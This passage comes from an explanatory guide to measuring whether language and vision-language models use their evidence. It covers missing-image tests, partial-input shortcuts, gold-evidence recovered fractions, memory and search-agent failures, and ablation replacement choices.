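- A response is *mirage-like* if the model gives the same answer without the image, in similar words. They compare the word counts of the two responses and require a similarity above 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1.
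- A response is *non-mirage-like* if, without the image, the model expresses uncertainty or says that it cannot answer.
- A response is *ambiguous* if the model answers confidently without the image but gives a different answer or description with it.

They added the ambiguous label because a changed answer has two possible explanations. The model may have used what the image showed, or the presence of any image may have led it to make up a different answer. The other two labels are also uncertain. A mirage-like response shows that the answer stays the same without the image, as "yellow" did above, but the model may still have used the image when it was present. A non-mirage-like response shows that the model detected the missing image, but it may still make little use of an image it does receive. Ben-Levi and colleagues call the label a behavioural proxy, which seems right. It can sort many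 responses into groups that probably differ in how much the image mattered, but it cannot show that the model ignored the image in a given case.

They then tested whether a probe, a small separate model that reads another model's internal states, could predict the label when the model was run with the image. They used pairs of responses about the same image, one with each label, so guessing would be right half the time. For Qwen3-32B-VL-Instruct, a simple linear probe was right 72.0% of the time on VQA-RAD, a radiology benchmark, but only 57–58% on two other benchmarks. Probes that used the difference between the two responses in a pair did much better, reaching 96.0% on VQA-RAD.

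So the internal states contain information related to whether an answer would stay the same without the image. That information could reflect neglect of the image, or how strongly the question suggests an answer. Based on differences between the benchmarks, Ben-Levi and colleagues propose that some mirages occur because the model answers from the text alone, and others because it forms a false internal picture and answers from that. They leave a causal test to future work. They also dropped two other labelling schemes because the probes predicted those labels less well, so the accuracy figures partly reflect the choice of labels.

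### A failed baseline does not clear the dataset

A dataset can contain shortcuts even when a partial-input baseline does no better than chance. Feng and colleagues built two datasets to show this. In the simpler one, they copied each SNLI example three times, gave each copy a different label, and replaced the premise with that label. A model given only the hypothesis cannot beat chance, because identical inputs have conflicting labels, but a model given the premise as well can get every example right by copying it.

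A premise-only baseline would expose that trick at once, so the other dataset hides the label from both halves. Its premises contain one of the code words A, C and E, and its hypotheses one of B, D and F. The pair determines the label:

| | B | D | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| **C** | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| **E** | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

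Each label appears once in every row and once in every column. If all nine pairs are equally common, either code word alone carries zero bits about the label, and the two together carry log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, which is enough to determine it. So if the dataset consists of just these nine pairs, both partial-input baselines get one in three right, while a full-input model can score 100% without understanding any language.

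Real datasets seem to have milder versions of this. Feng and colleagues trained a classifier on SNLI hypotheses plus one word, the last noun of the premise. Accuracy was 70.1% with the hypothesis alone, 74.6% with the added word, and 88.3% with the full input. The gain from the added word equals 15% of the examples that the hypothesis-only model got wrong, which researchers often treat as the "hard" part of a dataset. In one of these examples, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the added word is "camera". The classifier correctly answered "contradiction", apparently because captions that end in "camera" tend to describe people smiling.

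Feng and colleagues call this an artefact because the word looks useless to a human reader. That is debatable, since people do smile at cameras and the word is therefore weak evidence about the boy. But a model that relies on it uses very little of the premise, and a hypothesis-only baseline cannot detect this.

A low score from an ordinary model is even weaker evidence. Singla and colleagues conclude from their scores of 1–9% that text alone cannot answer their questions. They showed only that six open-weight models, with no training on the text of those questions, rarely answered them correctly. Their automatic judge recorded only whether each answer matched the correct one, so a reply that the image was missing counted as wrong. A model trained on thousands of similar questions without the images, like the one Asadi and colleagues trained on ReXVQA, might do better. The result does show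 that, of the correct answers behind the six models' scores of 40–69% on the original questions, few could have been reached without the images.

### Forced answers, an "unknown" option and missing-input notices

A model that has no information about an image will score about 50% on yes/no questions if it guesses and 0% if it declines to answer. The score without the image therefore depends on whether the test lets the model decline. Offering "unknown" as an answer may not fix this, because models often don't use it.

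Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, added such an option to POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a given object is in a picture. With no image and only "yes" and "no" on offer, seven open-weight models had scored between 50% and 57%, about what guessing would give. With the extra option, these are the percentages of questions on which each model chose "unknown":

| Model | No image | 75% noise | 75% of image blacked out | Normal image |
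|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0 | 81 | 5 | 1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0 | 78 | 9 | 3 |
| Molmo-7B | 0 | 16 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| InternVL3-8B | 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Six of the seven models never chose "unknown" when given no image. The yes/no format did not cause their definite answers, and an experimenter could not treat those answers as evidence that the models had information.

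Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-VL-32B chose "unknown" on about four fifths of the noisy images. When they could answer only "yes" or "no", their accuracy on these images was the lowest of the seven models (54% and 60%). They can evidently abstain when an image is unreadable, but they do not when it is missing. Lan and colleagues' conclusion that the models have little ability to express uncertainty is therefore too simple for these two. The abstention rate also depends on whether the experimenter removes the image by blanking it, adding noise or deleting it.

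Prompts can make models even more likely to answer without the input. When Asadi and colleagues removed the images from benchmarks to test accuracy, they kept the usual instructions, several of which told the model to answer from the image and select exactly one option. On their 200 questions without images, adding an instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate of confident answers to 90–100% for most models. Adding a line stating that the message had one attachment also raised the rate sharply.

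Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess. On all three benchmarks, its accuracy was lower than when they removed the image without telling it. On MMMU-Pro, it did better without the notice in 23 subjects, better with it in 5, and equally well in 2. They suggest that a model uses hidden patterns when it behaves as if it had an image, but not when it is told to guess. This may be right, but they tested only one model with one wording. The notice also asked for a reason based on the model's knowledge, and that request could itself have changed the answers.

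Whether to include the notice depends on the purpose of the test. Leaving it out shows what happens when an upload fails unnoticed, and keeps the prompt the same as in the run with the image. Including it is a fairer test of what the model can deduce when told that it has only the text. But GPT-5.1 scored higher without the notice, so benchmark makers who include it in every run will miss some of the questions that need no image. Running both versions takes little extra effort. In either version, the experimenter should count abstentions separately from wrong answers, to distinguish a model that declines to guess from one that guesses badly.

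## Compare no evidence, ordinary input and isolated evidence

A run without the input shows what a model can answer on its own, but not how much the evidence could have helped. Suppose a model gets 30% of questions right without a document and 50% with it. The questions it still gets wrong may be too hard for it even with the right paragraph, or it may answer most of them when given only that paragraph. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter needs a third run with only the relevant text.

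### The four conditions

In a 2026 preprint, Xia sets out a protocol in which a model answers each question under four conditions:

1. **No evidence.** The model receives only the question.
2. **Full context.** The model receives the whole text, in which the relevant passages sit among irrelevant ones.
3. **Retrieved evidence.** A search component picks pieces of the same text. In the main runs it ranked them by the words they share with the question and passed on the top three.
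4. **Gold evidence.** The model receives only the passages that annotators, or the program that generated the question, marked as supporting the answer.

The questions, model, answer format, settings and scoring rule stay the same across the three conditions, so differences between the scores come from the text given to the model. The score is F1, which measures word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one on a scale from 0 to 1.

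Call the scores with no evidence and with gold evidence S_no and S_gold, and let S_c be the score in the condition under study, such as full context. Isolated evidence raises the score by S_gold − S_no, and the condition under study raises it by S_c − S_no. The *recovered fraction* is the share of the possible gain that the model achieves:

R_c = (S_c − S_no) / (S_gold − S_no)

The formula gives 0 when the model scores no better with the text than with no evidence, and 1 when it scores as well as it does with the isolated evidence. It resembles the correction for guessing in the previous section, but uses the model's no-evidence score instead of the chance rate.

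Xia gives examples of what goes wrong if one of the three scores is missing. Two models both score 0.60 with the full text, but one scores 0.10 without evidence and the other 0.50, so the text added 0.50 for the first and only 0.10 for the second. In another pair, both models gain 0.30 from the full text. If isolated evidence would have added 0.40 for one and 0.80 for the other, they recovered 75% and 37.5% of the possible gain. The gap between the full-text and isolated-evidence scores is not enough either, because it can be small when the model already knew most of the answers.

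These are Xia's scores for three models on 200 synthetic questions and 200 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions combine facts from several passages. The last two columns are calculated from the formula.

| Task and model | None | Full | Retrieved | Gold | Recovered, full | Recovered, retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.241 | 0.733 | 0.590 | 0.767 | 0.94 | 0.66 |
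| HotpotQA, Qwen3-14B | 0.301 | 0.689 | 0.558 | 0.795 | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| HotpotQA, Gemma3-12B | 0.291 | 0.668 | 0.561 | 0.791 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Synthetic, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.000 | 0.538 | 0.975 | 0.903 | 0.60 | 1.08 |
| Synthetic, Qwen3-14B | 0.008 | 0.526 | 0.993 | 0.995 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| Synthetic, Gemma3-12B | 0.000 | 0.514 | 0.845 | 0.990 | 0.52 | 0.85 |

On HotpotQA, isolated evidence raised Qwen2.5-14B's score by 0.767 − 0.241 = 0.526, and the full text raised it by 0.733 − 0.241 = 0.492. The full text recovered 0.492/0.526, or about 0.94, of the gain from isolated evidence. The three retrieved pieces recovered only 0.66, probably because information was missing. The search had found every marked passage for just 54% of the questions. When Xia supplied sixteen pieces from a search that also compared meanings, that share rose to about 80% and Qwen2.5-14B's recovered fraction to 0.80.

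On the synthetic questions, the retrieved pieces recovered most or all of the possible gain, and the full text recovered only about half. Xia concludes that the models can use this evidence when it is compact but often fail to use it inside a long text.

### Why the preprint reports 0.906

Xia reports a recovered fraction of 0.906, not 0.94, for Qwen2.5-14B with the full HotpotQA text. The difference comes from the averaging. Xia sorted the 200 questions into 38 groups by features such as question type, and dropped 9 groups in which gold evidence did no better than no evidence. Xia then computed the fraction for each of the other 29 groups, set values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, and took a plain average.

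A plain average gives each group the same influence, however little the evidence helped there. In an invented example, gold evidence and the full text each add 0.80 to the score in one group. In another group, gold evidence adds 0.10 and the full text adds 0.05. The full text therefore achieves 1 and 0.5 of the gain from gold evidence, which average 0.75. Dividing the full text's total gain by gold evidence's total gain gives 0.85/0.90, or 0.94. Xia weighted the 29 real groups by how much gold evidence helped and got 0.948.

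The groups were also small, and the 9 that Xia dropped held only 13 questions in total. In a larger run with 500 questions, Xia dropped 3 of 46 groups, and the plain average over the rest was 0.845, although the score with the full text was again 0.733. It is probably better to quote the question-level figure, together with the three scores used to calculate it.

### The fall with length

Xia also generated 3,200 synthetic questions with texts of four lengths, and placed the evidence in each tenth of the text equally often. These are the recovered fractions with the full text:

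| Model | 4K tokens | 8K | 16K | 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.999 | 0.599 | 0.301 | 0.163 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.980 | 0.618 | 0.300 | 0.150 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.791 | 0.543 | 0.307 | 0.157 |

At 32K tokens, both Qwen models recovered almost nothing when the evidence was in the first eight tenths of the text. They recovered 0.43 and 0.50 when it was in the ninth tenth, and everything when it was in the last. Xia interprets this as a failure to find and use evidence in long inputs.

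The numbers also fit a simpler explanation, that the software passed on only the last 4,800 tokens of each text. The evidence would then survive in 60% of the 8K texts, 30% of the 16K texts and 15% of the 32K texts, which is very close to what all three models recovered. A real preference for recent text could produce a similar pattern, but it would be odd for three models from two developers to have the same limit.

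Xia set the software to accept 32,768 tokens and left the 32K texts out of the main comparison because some might be cut off. Leaving them out would not help if texts were cut off much earlier. In a separate test with inputs of the same four lengths, Qwen2.5-14B gave exactly the right answer 77.1% of the time from the full text. Its expected score would be about 51% if it could use only the last 4,800 tokens and the evidence was evenly spread. So the model itself probably has no such limit, and a fault in the set-up of the length experiment is a serious possibility.

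If the texts were cut, the models lacked the information rather than failing to use it. The main synthetic result would then be in doubt too, because it used texts of 4K to 16K tokens. Recording how many tokens the model processed for each question would show whether the texts were cut.

### When the ratio breaks down

The ratio is meaningless unless gold evidence raises the score. If the score is 0.70 without evidence, 0.60 with gold evidence and 0.50 with the full text, the ratio is −0.20/−0.10 = 2, which looks excellent even though the full text made the answers worse. If the scores without evidence and with gold evidence are equal, the ratio is undefined because its denominator is zero.

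A small positive gain is almost as much of a problem. If the reference scores are 0.70 and 0.72, a full-text score of 0.74 gives a fraction of 2, and one of 0.68 gives −1. The answers to a few questions could account for the difference between those two full-text scores.

In Xia's HotpotQA runs, all the groups without a positive gain consisted of comparison questions. With no evidence, Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.698 on its nine such groups, perhaps because the answer is easy to guess when the question names two candidates. Dropping these groups is reasonable, but the fraction then describes only questions on which evidence helps, so Xia also reports the plain scores on all questions.

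The fraction can exceed one because a model can score higher with retrieved pieces than with gold evidence. On the synthetic task, Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.975 with retrieved pieces and 0.903 with gold evidence, which gives 1.08. The retrieved pieces can include neighbouring text that helps the model understand the marked passage. Clipping such values to 1 makes a table easier to read but hides the cases where retrieved pieces gave the higher score. It also distorts averages. If two groups both have a true fraction of 1 but are measured at 0.8 and 1.2 by chance, their average is 1.0 before clipping and 0.9 after it.

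Incomplete gold evidence has a less visible effect. Annotators may mark a sentence about "the company" and leave out the earlier one that names it. Suppose a model scores 0 without evidence and 0.40 with the full text, and would score 0.80 with complete evidence. If the incomplete evidence raises the score only to 0.50, the recovered fraction is 0.80 instead of 0.50. The model then seems to use the full text well, and the test misses much of the underuse.

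The answer key can also be wrong. *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation* (2026) describes a question whose reference answer is 15 weeks, although the two dates are 81 days apart. A model that counts correctly will be marked wrong in every condition.

### Isolation changes several things at once

Gold evidence is shorter than the full text, leaves out passages that could mislead the model, and removes the need to identify which passages matter. A large gain under gold evidence shows that the model can answer from the right passage, but not which of these changes helped.

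Even the format of the replies can produce a gain. In one of Xia's side tests, Gemma3-12B gave exactly the right answer 52.1% of the time with the full text and 71.3% of the time with retrieved pieces. But the scoring software could not read 16.3% of the replies to the full text, while it could read all of the replies to the retrieved pieces. Among the readable replies to the full text, 62.2% were right, so format errors account for roughly half of the difference.

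Sorting the errors afterwards does not solve the problem. Xia wrote rules that label an error by comparing the passages a model cited with the gold ones. The rules matched the final human labels on only 154 of 300 sampled errors. They classified 74 errors as failures to combine passages, but only 16 were in that class according to the human labels.

Adding a condition between the full text and the gold evidence makes the comparison more informative. For example, an experimenter can keep the whole text and mark the gold passages with a visible label. If the label produces most of the gain seen with the gold evidence alone, the model's main difficulty was recognising which passages mattered. If it produces little of that gain, the cause may be length or competing text, which the next section explains how to separate.

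### Memory systems

An AI assistant with long-term memory can fail at more steps, because it has to store a fact, find it again and then use it. *MemTrace* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 memory systems on facts from the conversation histories of 20 users.

For 300 of the test questions, Long and colleagues checked whether a simple search could find the past session that contained the answer. The search missed the session for 21 questions and found it for 279, of which the memory system had answered 220 wrongly and 59 correctly. They conclude that the main problem is using evidence, not retrieving it, because failures with findable evidence outnumbered failures without it by about ten to one.

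They then took the questions that each system had failed even though the relevant session could be found, and gave a model the facts needed to answer them. The model answered 80.4% to 83.9% of these questions correctly, depending on which system's failures it was given, so most of them were answerable.

The conclusion about use goes further than the test allows. "Found" means only that the separate search located the right session, so the memory system may not have passed the right sentence to the model that wrote the answer. The system might have stored a poor summary of the session, or its own search might have missed the session. The gold test cannot rule out these failures, because a model that never received a fact will also improve when given it. Long and colleagues acknowledge that finding the session does not guarantee that the model saw the relevant part, and that the size of the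 imbalance depends on the search they used.

The case is stronger for Gemini-3-Flash, Qwen3.5-35B and GPT-5-nano, the three systems that put the whole visible history into the prompt. They failed on 80–83% of the 279 questions whose session the search could find, even though that session was in their input. The comparison is still not fully matched, because the test with gold facts seems to have used GPT-4o-mini instead of the original models.

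*Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) uses a design that separates the stages better. It compares accuracy in normal use with accuracy when the model receives the stored record directly, and with accuracy when it receives the original event. The total error then splits into three parts:

1 − normal = (stored − normal) + (original − stored) + (1 − original)

The terms on the right are the losses from searching the memory, writing it and everything else. Search accounted for only 6% of the total loss with a memory made of written notes, but for most of the loss with a memory that searches stored text. According to the paper, the last term includes losses from hard questions and side effects of the test as well as from poor reading.

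*MemAudit* (2026) similarly compares what a system's normal search returns with a dump of its entire memory. Evidence was often in the dump but not in the search results. MemTrace's separate search could have found the session in such cases, so MemTrace would count them as failures to use evidence.

The memory system may contribute to a wrong answer even when the right record reaches the model. *LongMemEval-V2* (2026) classes a wrong answer as a reading error if the returned text included the evidence, but notes that the memory system determined which extracts to show and how to present them.

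Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MEGAMEM*, used gold evidence to ask why answers get worse as a memory grows. Their system searched collections of company documents and passed at most 4,096 tokens to GPT-5.4, which answered 400 questions. These are the percentages of correct answers for two versions of the system:

| Version and evidence | 20M tokens searched | 60M | 250M |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniExtractor, retrieved | 84.00 | 78.25 | 73.50 |
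| MiniExtractor, gold | 82.50 | 84.00 | 82.25 |
| FullExtractor, retrieved | 70.25 | 66.00 | 56.25 |
| FullExtractor, gold | 85.75 | 85.00 | 83.75 |

As the collection grew, scores hardly changed with gold evidence but fell by 10.5 and 14 points with retrieved evidence. Song and colleagues attribute most of the decline to retrieval. This is convincing because any advantage from isolating the evidence alone should be about the same at every collection size. In the MiniExtractor version, the search also recovered fewer of the gold documents, down from 84% to 67%. Some of the decline may still come from reading, since a larger collection can supply more misleading documents.

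Retrieval explains the decline better than it explains the total number of errors. At 250 million tokens, the MiniExtractor version got 26.5% of the questions wrong, and it still got 17.75% wrong with gold evidence. Perfect search would therefore have removed only about a third of its errors, compared with 63% for the FullExtractor version.

At 20 million tokens, the MiniExtractor version scored slightly higher with retrieved evidence than with gold evidence. The gold scores differ between the two versions by up to 3.25 points, so differences of that size may be noise. Song and colleagues report no score without evidence, so the recovered fraction cannot be calculated exactly. If that score would be near zero, as seems plausible for private company records, the recovered fraction for the MiniExtractor version at the largest size is about 73.50/82.25, or 0.89.

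### Search agents

A search agent issues its own queries, reads the results and decides what to look for next. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested six agents on 830 difficult questions, using a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. Human annotators had marked the gold documents, which contain enough information to derive the answer.

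Liu and colleagues call an error a retrieval gap if the agent found no gold document, and a utilization gap if it found at least one. Retrieval gaps made up 48.0% of the errors for Kimi K2.6 and 51.6–64.1% for the other five agents.

This rule probably understates retrieval failures, because an error counts as a utilization gap if the agent found even one gold document, and the questions have 2.9 on average. With gpt-oss-120b, the agent had found only some of the gold documents in 43.2% of the utilization gaps. With Kimi K2.6, it had found all of them in 71.4% of the gaps, so that model's problem seems to be more in using what it finds.

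Runs that end without an answer complicate the count further. Tongyi DeepResearch failed to answer in 38.0% of its runs, mostly because its accumulated search results exceeded the model's input limit. Retrieval gaps made up 56.9% of all its errors, but 39.0% of the errors in runs that gave an answer.

In the gold test, Liu and colleagues gave the gold documents to GPT-4o, which answered 87.4% of the questions correctly, compared with an average of 59.5% for the six agents. They point out that this 28-point gain combines the effect of better documents with the effect of a different reader. To measure how well an agent uses evidence, an experimenter would have to give the gold documents to that agent's own model.

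They also make a more useful comparison, on 366 questions where some agents found a gold document and others did not. Agents answered correctly 73.8% of the time when they found one and 2.2% of the time when they did not. The 2.2% is a rough no-evidence score and suggests that memory from training contributed very little. But stronger agents may be better at both searching and reading, so the documents may not account for the whole difference.

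### Small models given the answer passage

In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, Pandey (2026) first asked four small models 756 questions without any supporting passage, and divided each model's questions into those it answered correctly ("known") and the rest ("unknown"). Pandey then gave the models a passage containing the answer with each question. Qwen2.5-7B still gave exactly the right answer to only 14.6% of its unknown questions. The figures were 12.8% for a model with 3 billion parameters, 10.0% for one with 1.5 billion and zero for one with 360 million.

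The passage also lowered accuracy on known questions, where Qwen2.5-7B kept only 58.4% of its correct answers. These questions made up 18.5% of the total, so the net effect was 0.815 × 14.6 − 0.185 × 41.6, a gain of about 4.2 percentage points. Some loss is built into this comparison because known questions start at 100% by definition, so any change to the prompt can only lower their score.

Pandey concludes that models of this size mostly fail to use what they retrieve, but the experiment does not establish that the passages gave them enough information to answer. A passage counted as gold if it contained the answer as a string, and the passages came from a sample of about 2% of Wikipedia. A passage about a football match in Denmark could therefore count as gold for the question of which country the Jutland Peninsula is in. Pandey acknowledges that some passages mention the answer only incidentally.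 Refusals made up 24% of the 7B model's failures, and some of them may have been correct.

Strict scoring also lowers the figures; counting wordy or partly matching answers as correct raises the 14.6% to about 21%. The passages may matter more. When Xia gave Llama-3.1-8B the annotated gold passages for HotpotQA questions, its F1 score rose from 0.282 to 0.761. Xia used a different model and more lenient scoring, but the result suggests that model size alone does not explain Pandey's results.

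### Why the dominant failure differs

The share of errors that involve missing evidence can vary by task even when the model and method stay the same. *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* (2026) examines a system that selects paragraphs to read before answering questions that combine several facts. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the system missed at least one required paragraph in 171 of its 457 errors on the HotpotQA benchmark (37%), but in only 30 of its 398 errors on the 2WikiMultiHopQA benchmark (8%).

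The studies above also differ in how hard the evidence is to find and to use. In MegaMem, a strong model reads a short extract from an enormous collection, so it is the search that gets worse as the collection grows. Liu and colleagues tested agents that look for obscure facts among 100,000 documents, and many never find the right document. In MemTrace, the search covers one user's conversations and usually finds the right session. But many questions ask how a fact changed over time, which requires putting several statements in order. The systems did much worse on these questions than on questions about a single state of the fact.

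The studies also use different criteria to separate retrieval failures from failures of use. Long and colleagues count evidence as reached if an outside search can find the session, and Liu and colleagues count it if the agent has found any one gold document. If both had required every necessary passage to be in the model's prompt, some of the failures they attribute to use would have counted as retrieval failures. Percentages from such studies are comparable only if the studies define reaching the evidence in the same way and the same model reads both the ordinary input and the gold evidence.

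## Choose how to remove the information

To test a model without the evidence, an experimenter can delete a passage, write "[REDACTED]" over it or hide it from the model's attention. These methods can give different scores for the same passage. Part of any drop in accuracy comes from the missing information, but part may come from the *replacement value*, which is whatever the experimenter puts in the gap.

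### Six methods

| Method | What it removes | What else changes | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The content and its place in the input | Length, the positions of later words, sometimes grammar | What does the model do if this never arrives? |
| Blank or placeholder | The content but not its place | The input may look odd, and may show that something is missing | What does the model do with a visible gap? |
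| Noise | Detail, by an adjustable amount | Texture and sharpness, in ways training may not have covered | How much damage can the answer survive? |
| Shuffling across examples | The link between this content and this question | Another example's content arrives, and may clash with the rest | Does it matter that the content belongs to this question? |
| Sampling from the conditional distribution | Whatever the rest of the input does not imply | Plausible content arrives, which may be false | What does the content add to the rest of the input? |
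| Blocking attention | Direct access from chosen later positions | Attention to everything else rises, and earlier copies of the content survive | Does the model need to read this directly, at this stage? |

Shuffling photographs among questions at random may replace the photograph of the blue banana with one of a street. Sampling from the conditional distribution draws a replacement that fits the rest of the input, so a question about a banana would get a picture of a banana, most often a yellow one. This requires a second model to generate the replacements.

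Deletion and blocking can also give different results for the same words. In *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning*, Yang, Getz and Wilcox (2026) trained small language models and tested whether the models preferred grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. They removed function words such as "the", "is" and "in" from the test sentences by deleting them or blocking attention to and from them. Overall, deletion lowered accuracy more. Yang and colleagues infer that the positions of these words help the models, since a blocked word still leaves a gap where a phrase begins. But deletion also produces strings like "dog happily chasing dog garden", which are rare in English, so some of the extra drop in accuracy may occur because the strings are unusual.

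### Deleting information and supplying false information

In an invented example, a model predicts the colour of fruit from photographs, and the four possible colours are equally common. It gives probability 0.97 to the colour in the photograph and 0.01 to each of the others. If the experimenter blanks the photograph and the model then gives 0.25 to each colour, it will be right a quarter of the time. If the experimenter instead swaps in a random photograph from another example, the model will also be right a quarter of the time, because that is how often the new fruit has the same colour as the original.

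Accuracy is the same in both cases, but the average loss, −log₂ p, is 2 bits with the blank and about 5 bits with the swapped photograph. The extra 3 bits arise because the model is now confident in a colour that is usually wrong. An experimenter can avoid this cost by averaging the model's probabilities over many replacements before computing the loss:

p(y | rest) = Σₓ p(y | x, rest) p(x | rest)

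Here x is a possible replacement and "rest" is the part of the input that stays. In the example, the averaged probability of the correct colour is 0.25 × 0.97 + 0.75 × 0.01 = 0.25, and the loss is 2 bits again.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the two effects *deletion* and *spoofing*. Deletion removes information that the model needs. Spoofing inserts information that can make the model treat the input as a different one, or can conflict with the remaining information and produce internal states that never arose in training. They mainly study internal components, but their definition of a component also covers the vector that represents an input word.

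Their remedy is to replace the component's value with the constant that does the least damage:

a* = argmin over a of E[L(M(X, a), M(X))]

M(X) is the model's normal output for input X, M(X, a) is its output with the component fixed at a, and L measures the difference between them. If a is the value that minimizes the average loss, no other replacement that is independent of the input can give a lower average loss. This holds even for random replacements, because their loss is an average of the losses from fixed values and so cannot be lower than the smallest of those losses.

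Li and Janson compared replacement values in GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right continuation is "John". For the median component, the loss with the best constant was 33.0% of the loss with the component's mean value, 17.7% of the loss with a value from another input, and 11.1% of the loss with zero. Li and Janson attribute the excess to spoofing. If they are right, most of a component's apparent importance under the older methods came from the replacement. The best constant is tuned to the task, however, so it can also push the model towards answers that are common there. The result is closer to the best the model could do without the component than to what it would ordinarily do.

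Replacement values from a deliberately chosen alternative input can harm performance a little or a lot. When Li and Janson took them from the same sentences with random new names, the loss was nearly as low as with the best constant. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that values from an alternative input lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct more than zeros or means did, because they drove the model towards the wrong answer. The results probably differ because random new names favour neither Mary nor John. Values that point to a wrong answer are useful for testing whether a model follows a piece of information, but they exaggerate how much lacking that information harms performance.

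Replacing components with zero can make a result look better than it should. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes a test that keeps only a small set of components and replaces all the others. The model's prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases when the replacement values were zero and in 3% when they came from other inputs. According to the paper, most of what the model computes at a position works against the word it finally predicts, so zeroing the other components also removes that opposition. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a model.

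### Distribution shift

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the altered inputs and the training inputs, and it can change the model's output by itself. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) give a simple example in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. A model learns to classify single words as positive or negative, and an experimenter measures each word's importance by replacing it with a special mask token. Every altered input is then just the mask token, which never appeared in the training data for the task. The model's output for that token depends largely on arbitrary factors such as the random initial values of the parameters, and so does every importance score.

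Hase and colleagues reject the usual complaint that nobody can tell whether the missing information or the unfamiliar input caused a drop. They argue that, for a given trained model, the replacement caused the drop, and that asking what would happen if the replacement were familiar means asking about a different model. They object to unfamiliar replacements for another reason, which is that people expect importance scores to reflect what a model learned from data. The usual complaint still seems right for diagnosing errors, because if any unfamiliar input would have caused the same drop, the drop is not evidence about the information that the experimenter removed.

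They compared five replacement methods on two text classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, using SNLI and a dataset of film-review sentiment. They trained ten copies of each model per dataset and removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random. Every method removed the same words, so differences in accuracy came from the method:

- Blocking attention to the removed words and replacing them with the mask token did best. The better of the two beat the third-best method by up to 5.5 points.
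- Deleting the words was up to 4.7 points worse than blocking attention for RoBERTa on the sentiment data.
- Setting the words' vectors to zero was up to 10.5 points worse than the mask token for BERT on the same data.
- Averaging over replacements from a language model was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method.

The last result is surprising because sampled words should look the most natural. Hase and colleagues use accuracy as a proxy for how familiar the altered inputs are to the model, but it may be a poor proxy here. With 80% of a sentence gone, the language model must generate most of it, and a fluent but false sentence can lower accuracy without looking unusual. The formula above gives the right average only if the replacements come in the right proportions.

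Their remedy is to train the model on altered inputs as well as normal ones. For each training example, they added a copy with the same label and only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its words. This improved accuracy on altered inputs by up to 22.9 points and nearly eliminated the differences between the methods they retested, which did not include averaging. Accuracy on normal inputs fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. The new training also changed the measured importance of words. In one test, which searches for the words whose removal lowers the model's confidence most, confidence fell by up to 24 points less after the new training.

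Some of the importance measured in ordinary models was therefore probably a reaction to strange inputs. But the new training also rewards a model for guessing from whatever words remain, including the give-away words that partial-input baselines exploit, so the two kinds of model may rely on different information. The remedy works best for someone who can train the model this way before using it. It cannot explain an error that an ordinary model has already made. (The next section takes up retraining.)

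### Hidden filler and the effect of length

The choice of what replaces the removed text matters even when that text is irrelevant. Models often do worse on long inputs, and the cause could be the length itself or the added content. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two causes by hiding the content.

Du and colleagues split short problems into evidence and a question, and put essays between them as filler. The problems covered school mathematics, multiple-choice knowledge questions (the MMLU benchmark), programming and adding up variables. With 30,000 tokens of input, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite the evidence and question exactly for 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%. The researchers then replaced the essays with blank spaces, and finally hid the filler so that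 the model could attend only to the evidence and the question. The position numbers still counted the hidden tokens, so the evidence and question stayed 30,000 positions apart.

Accuracy still fell with 30,000 hidden tokens, by 19.6 to 50 points across the four tasks for Llama and by 7.9 to 34 for Mistral-7B. Du and colleagues concluded that length alone hurts performance, even when the model can find all the evidence and nothing distracts it. Their programming results fit this conclusion poorly, because Llama lost 50 points with the filler hidden but only 19.4 with visible blank spaces. If hiding the filler only removed the distraction, it should not have hurt accuracy more than visible spaces did.

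*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) added the missing control, the same filler left visible. Each input contained a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ended by asking for the river's code. Liu gave each model four versions of each input: the statement alone, the statement in neutral filler, the statement in the same filler hidden from attention, and the statement among other statements in the same format. The neutral filler was random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. The three longer versions were equally long and had the statement in the same place.

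These results are for Qwen2.5-1.5B at 32,000 tokens, except the accuracy range for competing statements, which covers lengths from 8,000 to 32,000. The loss is log(p_short/p), where p_short is the probability of the correct code given the statement alone and p is its probability in the longer version.

| Text around the evidence | Accuracy | Median loss (nats) | Share of p_short that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
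| Neutral, visible | 0.96–0.99 | 0.004 | 99.6% |
| Neutral, hidden | 0.48–0.54 | 1.20 | 30% |
| Competing statements | 0.11–0.21 | 4.76 | 0.9% |

The middle row should have been the easiest of the three. A model's attention to the evidence is a share of a fixed total:

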